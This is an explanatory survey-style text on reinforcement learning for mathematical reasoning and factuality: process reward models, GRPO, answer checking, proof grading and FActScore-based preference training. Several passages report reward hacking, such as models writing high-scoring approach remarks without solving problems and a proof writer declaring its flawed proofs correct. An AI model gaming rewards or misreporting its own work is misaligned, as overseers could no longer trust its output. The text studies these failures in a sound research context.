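Before receiving any feedback, the later model scored 54.4 on MATH with SFT alone, 31.7 points above the finished 2023 model. Reinforcement learning added another 4.2 points. Most of the improvement between versions therefore came from training on far more SFT data, with answers written by a stronger teacher.

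### What each stage contributed

*WizardMath* also reports scores after each stage for smaller models. Each cell gives GSM8K, then MATH.

| Stage | GPT-2 XL 1.5B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 15.4 / 6.9 | 14.6 / 2.5 | 42.9 / 12.9 |
| After SFT on GPT-4's answers | 51.9 / 18.3 | 77.4 / 35.6 | 82.8 / 48.1 |
| After PPO with step scores | 55.8 / 22.1 | 81.7 / 39.9 | 87.2 / 52.7 |
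| After PPO with step and problem scores | 58.9 / 25.4 | 84.1 / 43.5 | 90.7 / 55.4 |

For Mistral 7B, SFT produced about five sixths of the total gain on both benchmarks. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 as the teacher for SFT, Mistral reached 76.7 and 43.5, which is 6.1 and 4.6 points lower than with GPT-4. This loss is at least as large as the later gain from step scores.

The feedback still made a difference. The developers also applied PPO with both reward models to seven models that other groups had fine-tuned on their own data, including MetaMath and Xwin-Math. All of them improved, by 5.3 to 9.1 points on GSM8K and 5.2 to 7.9 on MATH. These gains can't have come from WizardMath's SFT data, although GPT-4's knowledge could have reached the models through its labels.

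PPO's gains were smaller on other benchmarks. It raised Mistral's average over seven further sets of mathematics problems from 43.5 to 45.7, compared with gains of more than 7 points on GSM8K and MATH. It added 4.6 points on Math23k, a set of word problems, but only 0.5 on college mathematics. SFT had generalised much better, raising the same average from 13.4 to 43.5. All the reinforcement learning problems were derived from GSM8K and MATH, so the model may have learned mainly to avoid mistakes typical of those two.

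The gain from the problem scores is harder to explain. They added 2.4 to 3.6 points, nearly as much as the step scores, though they contain no information about the solutions. Perhaps they reduced the influence of garbled problems, for which even a good judge can't assign meaningful step scores. If so, deleting those problems before training might work as well and would not require a second reward model.

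A process reward model can also be used without further training to choose among several solutions. When Mistral sampled 256 solutions per MATH problem after SFT, the most common answer was right 57.5% of the time, and the process reward model's choice was right 61.7% of the time. Both beat the 52.7% that PPO with step scores achieved with a single solution, but they require generating 256 times as many solutions.

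### GPT-4's labels against human and automatic ones

To compare sources of feedback, the developers ran PPO on the same Mistral model with different reward models:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 82.8 | 48.1 |
| Outcome reward model | 84.6 | 49.6 |
| Steps labeled by people (PRM800K) | 85.4 | 50.8 |
| Steps labeled by repeated completions (Math-Shepherd) | 86.1 | 50.3 |
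| Steps labeled by Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8 | 51.5 |
| Steps labeled by GPT-4 | 87.2 | 52.7 |

Scoring each step using GPT-4's labels gave more than twice the gain of scoring the whole solution once. Labels from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, gave roughly 70% of the gain from GPT-4's labels, so the method doesn't require a proprietary judge.

*WizardMath* concludes that AI can label solution steps well, and the table supports this. The table does not show that GPT-4 marks steps more accurately than people do, because the reward model trained on GPT-4's labels had another advantage. GPT-4 marked WizardMath's own solutions to the kind of problem used in PPO, while the human labels in PRM800K cover only another model's solutions to MATH problems. The benchmarks also score only final answers, so they don't measure whether the steps improved.

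Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba made a more direct comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct label 860,000 solutions, labeled the same solutions by repeated completions, and trained a 7B process reward model on each set of labels. They trained a third model on PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench F1) | Choosing the best of 8 solutions (% correct) |
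|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, and worst for choosing solutions. The differences in the last column are small, and all three models did slightly worse than taking the most common answer (66.2). But the reversal makes sense, because choosing among solutions is scored only on the final answer, so a reward model isn't penalized for overlooking flawed reasoning. This may also explain GPT-4's lead over human labels in WizardMath.

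Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining two imperfect sources of labels, the judge and the repeated completions, than by using either alone. They kept only solutions for which both sources agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They also released a 7B model trained on a larger dataset filtered in the same way. It scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had helped to label its data.

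### How accurately models find wrong steps

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions. A model must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. The F1 score combines its accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions with its accuracy $b$ on correct ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that approves everything gets zero.

| Problems | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 93.2 | 82.4 |
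| MATH | 63.6 | 88.9 | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.4 | 87.2 | 67.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 53.5 | 82.4 | 66.3 |
| Average | 61.9 | 87.9 | 73.5 |

The GPT-4 labels used to train WizardMath were probably noisy, though PPO still improved the model. On MATH, the newer GPT-4o located the first error in 54.4% of flawed solutions and recognized 76.6% of correct ones as correct.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did far better than GPT-4o, especially on olympiad problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, also beat GPT-4o, with an average of 71.5. All these models date from 2024, and a developer today could use a much stronger judge.

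Errors are hardest to find in solutions that reach the right answer. In these solutions, Zhang and colleagues' 7B model found the error 53.9% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K and 13.9% for Math-Shepherd's. Several of the other process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Under the minimum-step rule, these models therefore often score little more than the final answer.

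Later tests are stricter. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses recent olympiad problems, mostly open-ended, with solutions by leading models. It also counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, whereas ProcessBench only requires models to find the first error. The last step about the garden would also count as wrong under this rule, even though its conclusion is true.

Good step labels remain valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method that beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still has the best overall result in the comparison, which the paper attributes to that model's large amount of step-level supervision. A model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

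### Process rewards in training since WizardMath

Process reward models have worked better for choosing solutions than for training models. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. The main danger is reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, warns that if the reward model favors steps that merely look plausible, training can make a model sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

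Cheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to how reinforcement learning normally assigns credit, which is to give each step the sum of all rewards from that step onward. In the garden example, step 1 would receive 0.97 + 0.08 + 0.90 = 1.95, although it leads directly to the mistake. In their experiments, this rule made training collapse almost at once. The models learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem without ever solving it.

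Their alternative extends the minimum-step rule to individual steps. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest score, and later steps receive 0, so steps 1 and 2 would get 0.08 and step 3 would get 0. With this rule, models trained on step scores matched models trained on checked final answers in 30% as many training steps. Cheng and colleagues used human labels from PRM800K, so the result supports the minimum rule but provides little evidence about AI labels.

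Some reward hacking remained, such as solutions squeezed into a single step. Checking the final answer for 10% of the problems reduced it further and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks. However, training could collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct.

Recent work mostly uses step scores to supplement answer checking, and often derives them from checked answers instead of a stronger model's judgments. *StepWiser* (2025) trains its step judge by reinforcement learning on labels derived from verified answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which needs no separate step labels. PRIME infers step rewards from final results and updates its reward model during training.

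Direct judgment by a larger model still appears in experiments. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 32B model checks solutions to a competition problem for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The later milestones are worth more so that a model gains little by stopping after the easy ones. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares each step with GSM8K's reference solution instead of using a judge. This takes little compute but can penalize a valid solution that uses a different method. For code, the survey describes a stricter safeguard that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct.

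## Training on a learned reward for mathematics: DeepSeekMath

WizardMath's step labels were GPT-4's judgments. DeepSeekMath, a 7B model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was also trained with a reward model, but its labeling method came from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) and needs no judge.

### Step labels from an answer key

To label a step, the developers give a second model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to that step. The completer finishes the solution several times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The soft label is the share of completions that are right. The hard label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise. Take the garden fence again, now with 5-meter sides, so that the right answer is 20 meters (the counts are invented):

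| Step | Completions that reach 20 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each side of the garden is 5 meters long. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. The distance around a square is its side times itself, so 5 × 5 = 25. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3. The garden needs 25 meters of fence. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A model writes the completions, but the ground truth is the answer key, not a model's judgment of whether each step is right.

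The labels still contain errors, because they depend on what the completer does next. In the table, step 2 got a good hard label despite its mistake because one completion corrected it. If a completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, at least one of four completions will succeed in 34% of cases, and at least one of eight in 57%. When people labeled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions, hard labels from four completions agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, and using more completions lowered the agreement. Soft labels got closer to the human labels with more completions. *Math-Shepherd* nevertheless used hard labels from eight completions, because they were simpler to train on and the resulting reward models performed about as well.

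The method makes a more basic error if the garden's sides are 4 meters long. The wrong step then gives 16, which is the right answer, so nearly every completion matches the answer key and the step gets a top label. The method therefore misses mistakes that still lead to the right answer, and catching those is what makes step labels attractive. This probably explains why Math-Shepherd's reward model missed most of the errors in solutions with right answers when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

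Even so, the labels worked for training. PPO with step scores raised a fine-tuned Mistral 7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. But the step-scoring reward model became less useful for choosing solutions as the model it trained improved. Before PPO, the solution it picked from 256 was correct more often than the most common answer on both benchmarks. After PPO, its picks were worse than the most common answer on MATH (41.1% against 42.3%) and only slightly better on GSM8K.

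### Group relative policy optimization

A reward of 0.7 does not tell an algorithm much by itself. On an easy problem most answers might score 0.9, and on a hard one most might score 0.2. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with a baseline $b$:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(o \mid q)\big],$$

where $q$ is the question and $o$ an answer that the model sampled. Any baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged, and one close to the expected reward makes the update much less noisy. PPO trains its value model to predict that expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses their average reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer an advantage:

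$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. Their squares average 0.095, so the standard deviation is about 0.308. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about 1.30, 0.65, −0.97 and −0.97. Training therefore makes the first two answers more likely, with twice as much weight on the first as on the second, and the last two less likely.

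The group average depends on each answer because it includes that answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only multiplies the difference between the answer's reward and the baseline by $(G-1)/G$, or 0.98 for a group of 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.59, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.52 would give the same four advantages. This keeps the size of updates steady, but when a reward model scores all the answers almost equally, its random errors are scaled up as if they were large differences in score.

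The advantages then go into a clipped objective like PPO's. Training maximizes the following quantity for token $t$ of answer $i$, averaged first over each answer's tokens and then over the group:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}.$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that sampled the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in the best answer adds $1.1 \times 1.30 = 1.43$ when it has become 10% more likely. Once it is more than 20% more likely, its contribution stays at 1.56. DeepSeekMath updated the model only once on each batch of answers, so every ratio was still 1 at the update and clipping had no effect. Clipping matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates.

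The last term is the KL penalty, which PPO usually subtracts from the reward and GRPO puts directly into the objective. For each token it is

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's probabilities under the current model and the reference model. The value is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise. A token that has become twice as likely gives $0.5 + 0.693 - 1 = 0.193$.

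In the version of GRPO described so far, every token in an answer shares one advantage. With a process reward model, GRPO can normalize the scores of all steps in the group and give each token the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests on a 1.3B model, this worked better than scoring each answer once. Cheng and colleagues later blamed the same kind of summing for the collapse of their training runs. DeepSeekMath's scores could be negative after normalization, so extra steps did not automatically add reward, which may be why its training did not collapse.

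### DeepSeekMath's results, stage by stage

The reinforcement learning run used about 144,000 English questions related to GSM8K and MATH, all taken from the SFT data. The model sampled 64 answers to each question, and $\beta$ was set to 0.04. The reward model started from DeepSeekMath's base model.

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH | MGSM-zh | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, before mathematics pretraining | 29.0 | 12.5 | – | 45.9 |
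| After mathematics pretraining | 64.2 | 36.2 | – | 71.7 |
| After SFT on 776,000 examples | 82.9 | 46.8 | 73.2 | 84.6 |
| After GRPO | 88.2 | 51.7 | 79.6 | 88.8 |

Scores on the two Chinese benchmarks rose by 6.4 and 4.2 points, although the reinforcement learning data contained no Chinese questions. This is good evidence that the model did not just memorize its training questions. It is weaker evidence that the gains transfer to new mathematics, because MGSM-zh consists of translated GSM8K problems and the SFT data already included Chinese school problems.

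Most of the improvement came from pretraining, before GRPO. DeepSeek collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, using a classifier that it retrained over four rounds of searching, and trained a coding model on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from this collection. That stage accounts for about 60% of the total gain on both GSM8K and MATH, while GRPO accounts for 9% and 13% respectively. The comparison is somewhat rough, because the pretrained models saw worked examples in the prompt and the rest of the pretraining mix may also have helped. A smaller experiment also suggests that the new collection improved results. After 150 billion tokens of training on it, a 1.3B model went from 2.9 to 23.8 on GSM8K, while the same amount of training on an older and smaller web collection raised the score only to 11.5.

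WizardMath's Mistral 7B model had almost the same scores as DeepSeekMath after SFT. PPO with GPT-4's step labels then added 4.4 points on GSM8K and 4.6 on MATH, while DeepSeekMath gained 5.3 and 4.9 without a judge. This suggests that a developer with an answer key doesn't need GPT-4, but it doesn't show that answer-key labels are better, because the base models, data and algorithms all differed.

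*DeepSeekMath* also compared training methods on the 1.3B model. The simplest method samples answers, keeps those that match the answer key and fine-tunes on them. Sampling from the current model as it trained worked clearly better than sampling once from the SFT model, mainly late in training, when the two models differed more. GRPO did better still. The paper attributes this to GRPO's graded rewards and its penalties for bad answers, but the comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the learned reward contributed. For the 7B model, DeepSeek tried retraining the reward model on fresh answers, mixed with 10% of the old data. This improved the results further, especially in the first round, which would be expected if reward models go out of date as quickly as Math-Shepherd's did.

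### Rewards from checking the answer directly

If the labels come from an answer key, a developer can skip the reward model and check each new answer against the key. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, sometimes with a small bonus for the right format. DeepSeek also used this method to train an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without SFT. According to *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

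The obvious benefit is that the model has no learned reward to exploit. *DeepSeekMath* had already warned that rewards can be unreliable, noting that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong even though trained annotators made them. A checker can still make mistakes, for instance when a fraction is written in an unusual way, but it makes far fewer.

The cost is that many questions produce no training signal. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick show that with such rewards the size of GRPO's update is proportional to

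$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of right answers. For a group of eight, this is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right and 0 when none are. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known success rates. Hard problems suffer most. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer, compared with 4% of groups of 64. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, throws unanimous groups away and samples more. A learned reward rarely has this problem, because two wrong answers seldom get exactly the same score.

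However, larger groups are not always worth the extra compute. Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with two group sizes. The models made similar average progress with both, and the smaller groups mainly made training noisier. GSM8K is easy for current models, so the result may not hold for problems that a model rarely solves.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

*DeepSeekMath* also compared K sampled answers per problem from before and after reinforcement learning, and the result started a long argument. Training raised the share of problems on which the most common answer was right (Maj@K), but not the share on which at least one answer was right (Pass@K).

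This can happen if, for example, a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote over 64 answers will usually be wrong, but at least one of the answers is almost certain to be right. If training raises the 30% to 60%, the vote will usually be right, while Pass@64 barely changes. DeepSeekMath concluded that training had made right answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. It suggested that this might be partly because the training questions all came from the SFT data.

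In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this much more widely, on models trained with checked answers in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

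Some of the base model's correct answers could be guesses, since it had hundreds of attempts at each problem. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The code results are also evidence against guessing, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. A further test measured the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions. The result supports their view, but the test covered only two problems.

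In the same study, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the base model however many attempts each was given. A teacher model can supply solutions that the student would never sample, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the student already produces.

#### The objection to the measure

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) accounted for guessing by counting an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure, a trained 32B model stayed well ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

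On two easier benchmarks, the base model soon caught up with the trained model, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The measure also depends on an 8B model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran this judge several times per solution and checked some difficult cases by hand, but it could still favor the trained model's tidier style.

They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions with sound reasoning, and let sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (not the KL weight). In a large group, the average advantages are

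$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for sound reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed reasoning}.$$

With $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, these come to about 0.72 and −0.48. Training therefore favors sound reasoning on average, although it still rewards each lucky guess. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because if $p$ is zero, there is no sound solution to reinforce.

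#### The objection to the training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that Pass@K falls because developers train too long on problems the model can already solve. Suppose one of eight sampled answers to a problem is right. If that matches the true success rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise Pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can make it fail on other problems.

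Their experiment fits this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average one-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where every answer in the group was wrong, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their setup gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so the model can learn what to avoid from these groups, whereas ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from them.

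The total can therefore fall even if training added something. The practical complaint still holds, because a developer who follows the usual schedule ends up with a model that can solve fewer problems in 256 attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to help models with the unsolved problems. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to only 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Over five models, Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points above the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This gain came from teaching and reinforcement learning combined, so it agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can add abilities that reinforcement learning alone does not.

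#### New combinations of old skills

Other studies test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced expressions first and stayed unreliable on some lopsided ones.

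*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that, on questions combining remembered facts with facts given in the prompt, reinforcement learning produced the combined skill only if the model had already learned the separate skills well enough. *Composition-RL* (2026) brought the idea closer to ordinary mathematics by chaining two problems so that the second needs the first one's answer. On chains of three problems, a 4B model trained on these pairs averaged 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on single problems. For a 30B model, the averages were 78.4% and 58.5%. Because these are average scores, they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with enough attempts.

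*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can become able to solve new problems just by getting more reliable at small steps. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of producing even one fully correct solution in 256 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about one attempt in eight.

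Bangera and Gupta (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a small study from November 2026. They followed a 1B model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning, planted three kinds of arithmetic mistake in its solutions, and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did equally well at every stage, which suggests that the model's internal representation of these errors hadn't changed. Its GSM8K score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of only three problems out of 128. Planted mistakes in grade-school arithmetic are also narrow evidence for the title's claim.

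The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the base model's limit. The later experiments fit that view, since ordinary training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and gains beyond that tend to appear when developers choose problems at that limit. Much of the evidence comes from Qwen models, some of which improve even when the rewards are random.

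### Grading proofs

Both sides accept that a right answer can come from bad reasoning. The problem is worse for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore returned to a learned judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, then used its grades as the reward for training a model to write such proofs.

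They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete, rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and then give a grade. Its reward was

$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is its own grade and $s$ the mathematician's.

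Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invents the errors it lists. To prevent this, *DeepSeekMath-V2* adds a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed errors exist and justify the grade. Mathematicians scored a set of proof analyses to train the meta-verifier, and the first grader's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so some of the rise may reflect its biases rather than better analyses.

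The proof writer also has to grade its own work, since DeepSeek had found that it tended to declare flawed proofs correct. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The second part is high only if the writer's grade matches the grader's and its analysis satisfies the meta-verifier. The highest possible rewards are:

| Grader's verdict | Writer's own grade | Highest reward |
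|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new labels. DeepSeek automated the labeling by running the grader many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. A proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no run found a real problem. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to mathematicians or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling. The paper reports that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks but gives no figures. A proof whose errors the grader and meta-verifier both miss would enter the training data labeled correct,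 and repeating the check would not help if they miss those errors every time.

The strongest evidence that the grading worked comes from mathematicians who assessed the finished model's proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. These results required a great deal of computation. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then revised for up to 16 rounds. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own grader marked those proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with that grader.

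## Reducing false claims with preference pairs ranked by accuracy

Language models often state false things as confidently as true ones. Researchers call false or unsupported statements hallucinations. A biography has no answer key like those used in mathematics, and most model-written biographies contain both true and false claims.

Most projects in this area check an answer's claims one at a time. Developers sample several answers to each prompt from the model they want to improve, use a language model to split each answer into single claims, and have a checker estimate which claims are true. The answer with the larger share of claims judged true becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair.

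### FActScore

The usual measure is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined as the share of an answer's claims that a chosen reference supports. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a reference $C$, it is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts it answers. Prompts that it declines to answer don't count.

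Take two invented answers to a request for a short biography of Marie Curie:

- Answer A: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes and discovered penicillin."
- Answer B: "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Paris in 1867. She won three Nobel Prizes."

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Physicist; chemist; born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won two Nobel Prizes | Discovered penicillin | 5/6 = 83% |
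| B | Physicist; born in 1867 | Born in Paris; won three Nobel Prizes | 2/4 = 50% |

A becomes the preferred answer, although it contains the worst error of the three. FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so inventing a major discovery lowers the score by the same amount as getting a birthplace wrong.

It also doesn't account for how much an answer leaves out. "Marie Curie was a physicist" scores 100% and would rank above A. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by saying ten times that Biden is a human. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

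Min and colleagues first had people check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for the rarest, and claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. An automated version used language models to split the answer into claims and check them, and it estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source implementation of the same two steps.

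### Checking claims with Wikipedia or with the model's confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used this measure to create training data in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Their first dataset had ten biographies of each of 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so the training set had up to 13,320 pairs before they removed ties. A second dataset had six questions about each of 200 medical conditions, for example what the symptoms of a stroke are.

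One of the two checkers compared is FActScore's, which uses GPT-3.5 to split an answer into claims and a small Llama model to check whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each one.

The second checker needs no reference. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model then answers the question 20 times. If the most common answer comes up 17 times, the claim scores 0.85. The idea is that a model tends to give consistent answers about things it knows and varied ones when it guesses.

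As Tian and colleagues describe it, this score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer agrees with the claim. A biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flutist would produce the same question and the same score of 0.85. The checker measures how sure the model is about a topic more than whether a particular claim is right. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The answers always came from Llama 1 7B, so Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 using an older model's confidence.

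The table gives the share of false claims, with the average number of true and false claims per answer in brackets. The shares don't always match the counts exactly, probably because they are averages over answers.

| Model and task | After SFT | After DPO, Wikipedia checker | After DPO, confidence checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, biographies | 43.2% (13.8 / 12.2) | 18.8% (14.8 / 3.8) | 21.7% (10.6 / 2.9) |
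| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 29.9% (12.2 / 5.2) | 10.5% (17.1 / 2.0) | 15.4% (11.3 / 2.1) |
| Llama 1 7B, medical | 37.0% (10.8 / 6.3) | 29.3% (10.9 / 4.5) | 35.8% (12.3 / 6.9) |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | 36.5% (11.8 / 6.8) | 21.7% (12.5 / 3.5) | 29.6% (11.4 / 4.8) |

With the Wikipedia checker, both models made fewer false claims and at least as many true ones. With the confidence checker, they made fewer true claims in three of the four cases, and in the fourth, Llama 1's medical answers, false claims increased. This may be because the confidence checker mainly trained the models to stay with topics on which their confidence was high. Still, it halved the error rate in Llama 2's biographies without any reference text.

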